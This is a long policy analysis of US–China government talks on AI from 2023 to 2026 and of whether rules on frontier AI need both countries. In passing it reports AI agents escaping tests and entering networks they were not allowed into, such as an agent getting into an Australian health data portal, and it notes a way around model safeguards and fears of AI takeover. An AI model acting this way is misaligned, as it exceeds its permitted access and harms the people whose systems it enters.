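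On 8 September, the FBI and two American intelligence and security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had signed the Seoul safety commitments. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described millions of exchanges with American models since 2024 and called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

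China replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". This reply is about American motives rather than the companies' conduct, so both accusations could be true. The six companies may have distilled American models on a huge scale, and Washington may also welcome a reason to restrict them.

The suspicion that the Chinese government knew about distillation and did nothing probably hurts the chances of an agreement most. Any deal on frontier AI would depend on Beijing policing its own companies, and American officials who hold this suspicion will doubt that it would. Chinese officials may expect Washington to use reports of violations as an excuse for new restrictions. The two governments have raised these complaints at meetings, but no neutral body can examine the evidence and decide who is right.

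The accusation also weakens one argument for racing. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, much of their progress depends on American models continuing to improve. A pause in the United States would then slow China down as well, so American officials cannot easily hold both that China's AI is mostly copied and that China would race ahead as soon as the United States slowed down. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, through distillation or other routes, which is why it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The 81% comes from the model's assumptions, not from data on Chinese companies.

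## US–China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have been talking to each other about AI since 2023, and their presidents have discussed it at at least five meetings. The governments have agreed three times to hold talks, once to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and once to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these agreements is legally binding. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, and the differences often show what each side wanted.

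### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. AI was a minor item at the meeting. Biden mainly wanted to restore the military contacts that China had cut off in 2022, and Xi objected to American export controls. They agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI.

The White House said those talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. China's account listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation and did not limit it to risks. The same disagreement came up in Geneva.

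### Geneva, May 2024

The first session took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides discussed the technology's risks and global governance, according to Lu (2026) in *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for AI between China and the US?"), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV.

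American officials had said beforehand that they would discuss the dangers of AI but would not bargain over restrictions on technology. The Chinese delegation objected to the restrictions anyway, and argued for the UN as the main forum for AI rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session, which had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

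Each side had a defensible position. The United States did not want to give up its chip controls in exchange for safety talks. If China had agreed to discuss only the dangers of AI, it would have been reassuring a rival that was still trying to slow it down.

### The nuclear weapons statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two accounts are unusually similar on this point.

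The United States had made the same commitment in 2022, along with Britain and France, and had urged China and Russia to follow. China's agreement was therefore a diplomatic gain for the United States, though Xi probably conceded little, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war.

The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that inform that decision. Both militaries can still use AI to interpret radar data and satellite images, and a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning would still be under human control. The two leaders set up no means of verification and no further talks on the subject.

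### Beijing, May 2026

Lu's chronology has no entry for the next eighteen months. Trump then made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years. According to Lu, Trump and Xi had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to hold a government dialogue, as Biden and Xi had agreed to do two and a half years earlier.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". The White House presented a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how the two countries should treat each other. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu concludes that they meant different things by it.

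Specialists also disagreed about what the visit had done for AI. Fudan University (2026) said it had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

China said little in public over the following months. On 7 September an AFP journalist asked the foreign ministry about an AI dialogue expected within weeks, perhaps in mid-September. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, Phoenix Television reported.

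### Washington, September 2026

The session did take place, during the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations, in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September as the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so it was the first only under the trade mechanism. The ministry gave no details of the discussion.

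Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The week before, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, had told a defence conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, ABC News reported.

China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the AI agreement in seventh place, between drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts together. They are three sentences each and nearly identical, but the differences are informative:

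| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

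The name comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" because it suggests something fake. On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Lu. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason for some caution when American officials report what Xi has accepted.

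The term "superintelligence" could also cause confusion, because researchers normally use it for AI far more capable than people. If officials took it in that sense, a channel for "SI incidents" might not cover any accident that has happened so far. The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so it probably does not intend such a narrow channel, but a more serious agreement would need to define the term.

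### The dialogue's mandate, level and subjects

The mandate is to "exchange views", which does not require either government to decide anything. But it covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, which makes it broader than the talks Biden's officials wanted in 2024 and closer to China's position. On 28 September, Xinhua's Japanese service quoted the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as calling communication with the United States an important way to spread AI's benefits widely. Guo also repeated that the UN should have the central role in global governance.

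Neither text names anyone to lead the dialogue, but there are clues. The September session was part of the trade consultations, and the American official who has said most about the dialogue is Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, Mao said to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The answer suggests that another ministry has taken over from the foreign ministry, which led China's delegation in Geneva.

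Having the trade negotiators run the dialogue would have advantages. They meet often, and Bessent is close to Trump, while the officials in Geneva had no second meeting. But AI could become a bargaining chip in disputes about soybeans and tariffs, and either side could cancel a session to protest something unrelated. Neither country's trade negotiators specialize in testing AI models, so they would need to bring people who do.

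Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

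The Chinese government did not list these subjects in September. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the speech, mentions the general aim of guarding against shared risks. It omits the specific subjects and Bessent's warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Chinese officials may be happy with the agenda, but so far the public evidence for it comes only from the US side.

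Testing is the most practical item, and a bilateral exchange could partly make up for China's absence from the international network of AI institutes. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chan also warned that distrust could hold cooperation back.

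### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. It is meant for cases such as an American company's AI agent breaking out of a test and getting into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese security staff would see an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably take it for an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and how to block the agent.

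Such a case is plausible. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch, lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models acted outside the limits of their tests. The models included some from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, so either country could have to send the warning.

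It is unclear whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said shortly after the summit that it already was, according to Lu. Rudd also said the two sides had agreed on it in principle in May. But in November Bessent still described it as something the countries were setting up. Bessent is more likely to know, though Rudd may have meant an informal arrangement between officials.

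According to EconoTimes, the governments have not announced who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The Cold War hotline, which people often compare to the AI channel, also began without an agreement on when each side should warn the other. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it began operating that August as an encrypted telegraph link. They did not sign an agreement on when to warn each other until 1971. It covered accidental or unauthorised incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems.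 The hotline was useful in the meantime, so the AI channel could be too, although AI can change a great deal in eight years.

A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about, so the hotline will work only if companies detect incidents quickly and tell their own government first. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a health data portal run by the Australian government. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told Australia on 10 September, Lu reports. If a Chinese agency had owned the portal, a warning through even a perfect hotline would have arrived almost three months late.

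Open models may also be impossible to shut down after an alert. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but many leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and run their own copies. In that case, Beijing could at most tell Washington what to look for.

A crisis channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". On paper, the AI channel is separate from military crisis communication, but both would have to deal with an AI accident that looked like an attack.

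### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next session of the AI dialogue was due by then, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Sources differ on what the presidents agreed about AI.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was a request, not an agreement. The account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor an understanding about military AI.

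The next day Bessent told CNBC that there was such an understanding, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first version would cover every drone and targeting program, while the second would allow a lot of autonomy once an operation has begun.

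The two accounts are compatible if Xi agreed to a general principle and Bessent made it more specific. Or Xi may have agreed to more than China wanted to publish. Without a text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the understanding. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

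A recent near miss shows why "involved" needs a definition. Lu cites a CNN report from September about a US military patrol. An AI chatbot helped an analyst write an intelligence report that wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officers rechecked the report and found the mistake. Humans were involved at every step and still nearly acted on the error. The officers prevented the boarding because they had the time and authority to question the report.

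The American military also faces pressure in the other direction. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" and spoke of winning the race in military AI. Militaries want AI in large part because it speeds up decisions, and a careful human check takes time. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute would be involved in each decision but would not have time to judge whether it was right.

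Trump also used the APEC summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This does not rule out a bilateral deal, which he seems more comfortable with. But a deal that limited US companies would conflict with his position in September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States could lose its lead.

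Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including access through data centres abroad. In the CNBC interview, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

It is unclear whether officials held the session planned for November. They may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. If they missed the date, that would be a bad sign, because the Geneva talks also ended when nobody arranged a second session. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. The unfinished business Reuters listed for Miami was about tariffs.

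### Analysts who see an opening, and those who expect little

Hardly any analysts expect a formal agreement soon. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called one "near impossible" before the September summit, according to ABC News. Analysts mostly disagree about whether smaller steps are worth much. Sacks thinks they are, and argued that the two presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, which they have now more or less done. The analysts CBS News cited also saw no major breakthroughs at the summit, but valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

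In the German Marshall Fund article, Welch advised low expectations because earlier contacts had produced little except frustration and the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models. But Welch also thought that talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination, since the summer's incidents had made the dangers harder to ignore. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported slowing frontier development. Despite its dislike of regulation, the Trump administration has a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, which gives American officials some experience to exchange with China.

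Lu quotes a more basic argument for optimism from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. This is convincing about motives. But during the Cold War both governments knew what a nuclear war would look like, whereas American and Chinese officials may not agree on how likely an AI takeover is, or on whether slowing down would prevent it. A government that fears a takeover could also conclude that the safest course is to develop advanced AI first.

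Past evidence favours the sceptics. The Geneva talks led to no second round, and the promises of May and September 2026 partly repeated the promise of 2023. The Lima statement is the best counterexample, but it came from a meeting of presidents, and it is unclear whether the Geneva talks contributed to it.

Bessent told the New York audience that American and Chinese leaders had never before met as often in one year as in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each meeting gives officials a deadline to have something ready. Bessent also said that the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between the countries. This is a weakness, because the Geneva dialogue did not outlast Biden's presidency and the current one could end the same way.

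### Whether the dialogue contradicts the AI100 panel

The AI100 panel wrote most of its report before the Beijing summit. "No progress" was a fair description of the bilateral talks then, because they had been stalled since Lima. The panel published the report on the day of Bessent's speech in New York, but none of the twelve takeaways is about the September agreement.

By November the panel's verdict needed qualifying, because the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which had existed in the spring. The panel was still right if progress means rules that limit frontier AI, since nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in September would stop a company from training or releasing a model. If progress means that the main powers are moving closer together, the agreement is evidence against the verdict, but only weak evidence until officials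 have met regularly or used the channel.

The harsher claim in Kommersant's summary, that the texts from the talks have no "normative effect", was about declarations from international meetings. The Lima statement has no legal force either, but two years later, under a different American president, both governments still spoke of human control. By Bessent's account, they had extended the principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations. If China confirms that in writing, it will be good evidence that a non-binding sentence can change what the two countries expect of each other.

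## Whether rules on AI risks need both countries

According to a claim in Kommersant, rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. This is false if it means any rules at all, since the EU, California and South Korea have already made some. It is probably true for now of a worldwide limit on frontier AI, but it is doubtful that a deal between the two countries would be enough.

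### Laws that needed no US–China agreement

The EU's AI Act is the biggest counterexample. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Every developer must document its model, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

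In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, so the delay matters less for frontier AI than for employers and banks. But the delay fits what Chatham House describes as a wider European shift from safety towards "competitiveness". Before the Act passed, France and Germany had lobbied to weaken its requirements for general-purpose models.

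The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, so it applies to OpenAI and Alibaba as well as France's Mistral. It does not apply to military systems or, for the most part, to models still in development. A developer that never offers its model in the EU has no obligations under the Act, even if the model could do harm there.

Chatham House calls the EU's code of practice for these models non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. This is true of the code, which Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the duties behind it are law, and a company that ignores the code must show in another way that it complies with them. Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. *Global Ambitions, Domestic Doubts* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

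California's law on safety frameworks has a wider reach than a state law normally would, because several leading American developers have their headquarters there. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state went further in November 2026 and proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, though most did not concern frontier models.

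Stanford HAI also lists national laws in South Korea, Japan and Italy. Their reach over foreign developers varies a lot:

| Law | What it requires | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Any company that offers a model in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No exemption for foreign companies, but little hold on those without assets in the United States |
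| South Korea's AI framework act | Risk management for models trained with very large amounts of compute, labels on AI content | Services that affect Korean users; large foreign companies must appoint a local representative |
| Japan's AI promotion act | Cooperation with government policy, without fines | Foreign companies can ignore it at little cost |
| Italy's AI law | National rules alongside the EU Act, penalties for some unlawful uses | Adds little to the EU Act for model developers |
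| China's labelling rules | Labels on AI-generated content | Services offered in China, where most leading American models are unavailable |

A law with broad reach has little effect without penalties. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a grace period of at least a year.

China and California each regulated companies at home without needing the other's permission, which is evidence against the literal claim that rules on AI risks need both countries. But the federal government could still undo state laws like California's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to work against state AI laws, five months after the Senate had removed a ten-year ban on such laws from a spending bill. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has instead proposed a federal law that would set a minimum standard.

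### How concentrated frontier AI is

None of these laws stops a company in another country from training a dangerous model. A worldwide limit would have to do that, and most of the companies it would affect are currently American or Chinese. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) and its policy chapter. The computing figures come from a 2025 Epoch AI dataset that covered only part of the world's large AI clusters.

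| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models released up to 2025 | 1,618 (44%) | 849 (23%) | 1,218 (33%) |
| Share of AI computing power | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Europe: $20.9 billion |
| Best score on Arena, early 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | Lower |

The count of models overstates the strength of the rest of the world because it includes small and specialised models. Britain has 229 and France 141, but few of those were ever near the frontier. The investment figures probably understate China's strength. Chatham House cites a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025, nearly eight times the figure here, presumably because it includes state spending.

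Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI describes the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7%, which is the 39-point difference between the two scores divided by the lower one. That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

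The lead is small, and the two countries have traded first place several times since early 2025. But Arena measures which answers people like, and a model could score well without being good at finding security flaws or designing a virus. The score also predates Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The gap in dangerous capabilities could therefore be much wider than the gap in Arena scores.

A limit depends more on the United States than on China. If only the United States restrained its developers, the limit would cover about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch's data, and Chinese developers would lose the American models they are accused of distilling. If only China acted, the most capable models would be unaffected. An American limit without China might therefore work for a while, but probably not for long if Chinese companies are as close behind as they appear from the Arena scores.

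Open models make it even harder for one country to act alone. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in 2025, after the gap almost disappeared in 2024. If a Chinese company published an open model that exceeded an American limit, people in the United States could download it within hours, and nobody could recall those copies even if the EU fined the company.

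This concentration may not last. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. Of these, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Only 10% answered near the middle of the scale. If the majority is right, a limit in 2035 will still need the United States and China, but also many others.

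### A coalition of middle powers

In September 2026 a group of countries without the United States or China made the most direct attempt so far to get around the deadlock. On the 21st, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that the rapid development of these models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and refers to recent cases of AI systems bypassing safeguards in tests.

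The appeal began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and the Netherlands, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported support from 21 countries and the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries supported it, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026). The signatories want mandatory safety tests, independent oversight and possibly an international body to carry out the oversight.

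This demand is more specific than anything in the four summit declarations, and it falls on other countries' companies. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out that the absence of the United States and China left it uncertain whether global frontier rules could work. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump was promoting "Super Intelligence" at the UN while these leaders were there calling for safeguards.

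The coalition's best means of pressure is its market. If the EU, Norway and the others refused to let companies sell untested models, developers would have to weigh the cost of testing against losing hundreds of millions of customers. Most would probably test, since they already do much of this work and a second set of tests costs little compared with training. Beijing would matter less here than Washington, because Chinese developers that publish open models don't depend on European sales in the same way and are harder to pressure.

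But the US can also cut off the coalition's access to American models. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and ordered the company to end access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", the trade publication Capacity reported.

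A European government that threatens to block an American model now has to consider that Washington might block it first, which will make some governments cautious. Chatham House argues that worries about access have already reduced middle powers' appetite for strict rules, and that the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries copy EU regulation, has yet to appear in AI. The September appeal is some evidence that the appetite for strict rules has not shrunk, since 26 governments asked for mandatory testing three months after the cutoff, but asking for testing is a much smaller step than refusing a model.

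### Control of the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more influence over AI than their own models would suggest, because companies there supply much of what is needed to make advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply any customer that did not accept safety inspections. Neither the United States nor China could replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories within a few years, so both would have to take the demand seriously.

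In practice this would require these governments to defy Washington. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims authority to control exports of many foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence. So far, the United States has been able to use the supply chain for its own policy. The Dutch government has withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, after pressure from Washington. China could also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and has already restricted their export.

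The route works much better with American support. The United States and its partners could use the supply chain to limit frontier AI in China without China's consent, and to some extent they already do. This would be a rule made without US–China cooperation, but it would bind only China. It would also take effect slowly, because chips that companies already own would keep working.

### Agreement among companies

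Companies could in theory agree on limits faster than governments. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made commitments about slowing AI down. A group of experts assessed these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). OpenAI also joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had written that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, mainly because AI models might soon train their own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control.

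On 9 November, the day before AI100 published its report, governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris and pledged in a declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Teige (2026) writes in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the declaration puts a particular obligation on the people who build the models. The declaration therefore combines the middle-power route with the company route. It is a pledge, like the one in Seoul, and is too recent to have shown results.

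*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies have their headquarters in the same city, are subject to the same laws and had done a similar exercise in 2025. Their failure to agree, even about models that anyone can already use, shows that national rivalry is not the only obstacle to cooperation.

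Companies that want to agree on a slowdown will also need governments eventually. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so American developers might need the US government's permission. Chinese developers would need their own government to at least tolerate their participation, and if they didn't join, the companies in the pact would lose market share to those outside it. Leaving regulation to companies also raises an objection of principle. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the UN that the AI industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies", according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

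### The landmine ban and the test ban

The most successful treaty that middle powers made without the United States or China is probably the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to negotiate outside the UN's disarmament forum, where any one country could block agreement. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

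The ban on anti-personnel mines also affected countries that never joined it. The United States has hardly used these mines since 1991, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. This suggests that governments can stigmatise an AI practice without the consent of the largest powers. Companies that sell to the public may be more sensitive to stigma than armies are.

AI differs from landmines mainly in where the harm comes from. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever China does. But banning frontier training doesn't protect a country without frontier developers in the same way, because a model trained abroad can still attack its hospitals. Landmines were also a cheap weapon of limited military value, while the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as decisive for their economies and armed forces.

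The treaty has also weakened. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Baltic states, Poland and Finland decided they needed mines again. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president helped launch the appeal on frontier AI. Governments that feel threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty may leave it, and they would probably also be willing to abandon an AI limit that their rivals ignored.

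After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the 1963 partial nuclear test ban in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than 100 other countries then signed it. The superpowers had to lead because they carried out nearly all the tests. The same logic applies to frontier AI today, with the United States and China as the leading powers.

AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Atmospheric explosions leave radioactive debris that other countries can pick up from thousands of kilometres away, so the test ban treaty needed no inspectors. A training run leaves no such trace, so verification would have to rely on finding chips and data centres. In this respect, a limit on AI is more like a ban on underground tests, which the negotiators left out of the treaty.

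### What a deal between the two would leave out

The test ban is also the best evidence that a deal between the leading powers may not be enough. France and China refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, little more than a year after the signing, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop new countries from building bombs or slow the arms race much.

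An AI agreement could leave similar gaps. The United States and China might limit the training of very large models while their companies improved smaller ones. Developers in Europe, the Gulf or elsewhere could build on open models already available, and the two governments would have to stop exports and cloud services to prevent this.

The counterargument is that a deal would change what the two governments want from other countries. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some limits, they shared an interest in keeping others from catching up, and they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and China supply most of the world's leading models, and the United States has great influence over the supply of chips. If they wanted third countries to comply, they could put strong pressure on any that refused. Cooperation between them would then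 be a good start, though third countries would reasonably ask why two rivals should decide who may build advanced AI.

### Whether only a crisis will bring coordination

Chatham House thinks neither country will sign an enforceable agreement under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own industry, so it gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. International institutions are too weak to pressure either country, and developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Governments will therefore act together only when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of coordinating, which probably means after a disaster.

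Many specialists find this plausible. In the CFR survey, more than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent, and more than 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make it more coherent. A binding treaty would do so almost by definition, so the answer about an accident is more informative. The test ban, which followed the Cuban missile crisis by ten months, is some historical support.

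But crises can also drive governments apart. COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, and the United States and China spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. Governments adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States did not join. The export controls of June 2026 are a small example from AI. They reportedly began with the discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Washington's first response was to cut off foreign access, including for allies.

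An accident that plainly threatened everyone and was no one's fault might bring the two governments together, but an AI attack on a power grid could end their dialogue if each suspected the other. More than 60% of the experts in the CFR survey thought a serious accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, which could happen with stricter national control and no agreement between the two countries.

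There is also evidence that some coordination can begin without a disaster. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argued in July that the major powers were beginning to agree about catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. The US–China dialogue agreed in September fits that argument, although it has produced no limits. Incidents in which models escaped their tests did no great damage, yet 26 governments cited such cases when they asked for mandatory testing. A series of smaller warnings might prompt some of the coordination that Chatham House expects a crisis to bring about.

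Waiting is also a bad plan if the first serious accident is irreversible. Hashim and colleagues describe safety advocates who have given up on policy because they fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help, possibly by the summer of 2027, and argue that this despair is premature. If the fear is justified, though, a crisis could be over before the two governments agreed on what was happening.
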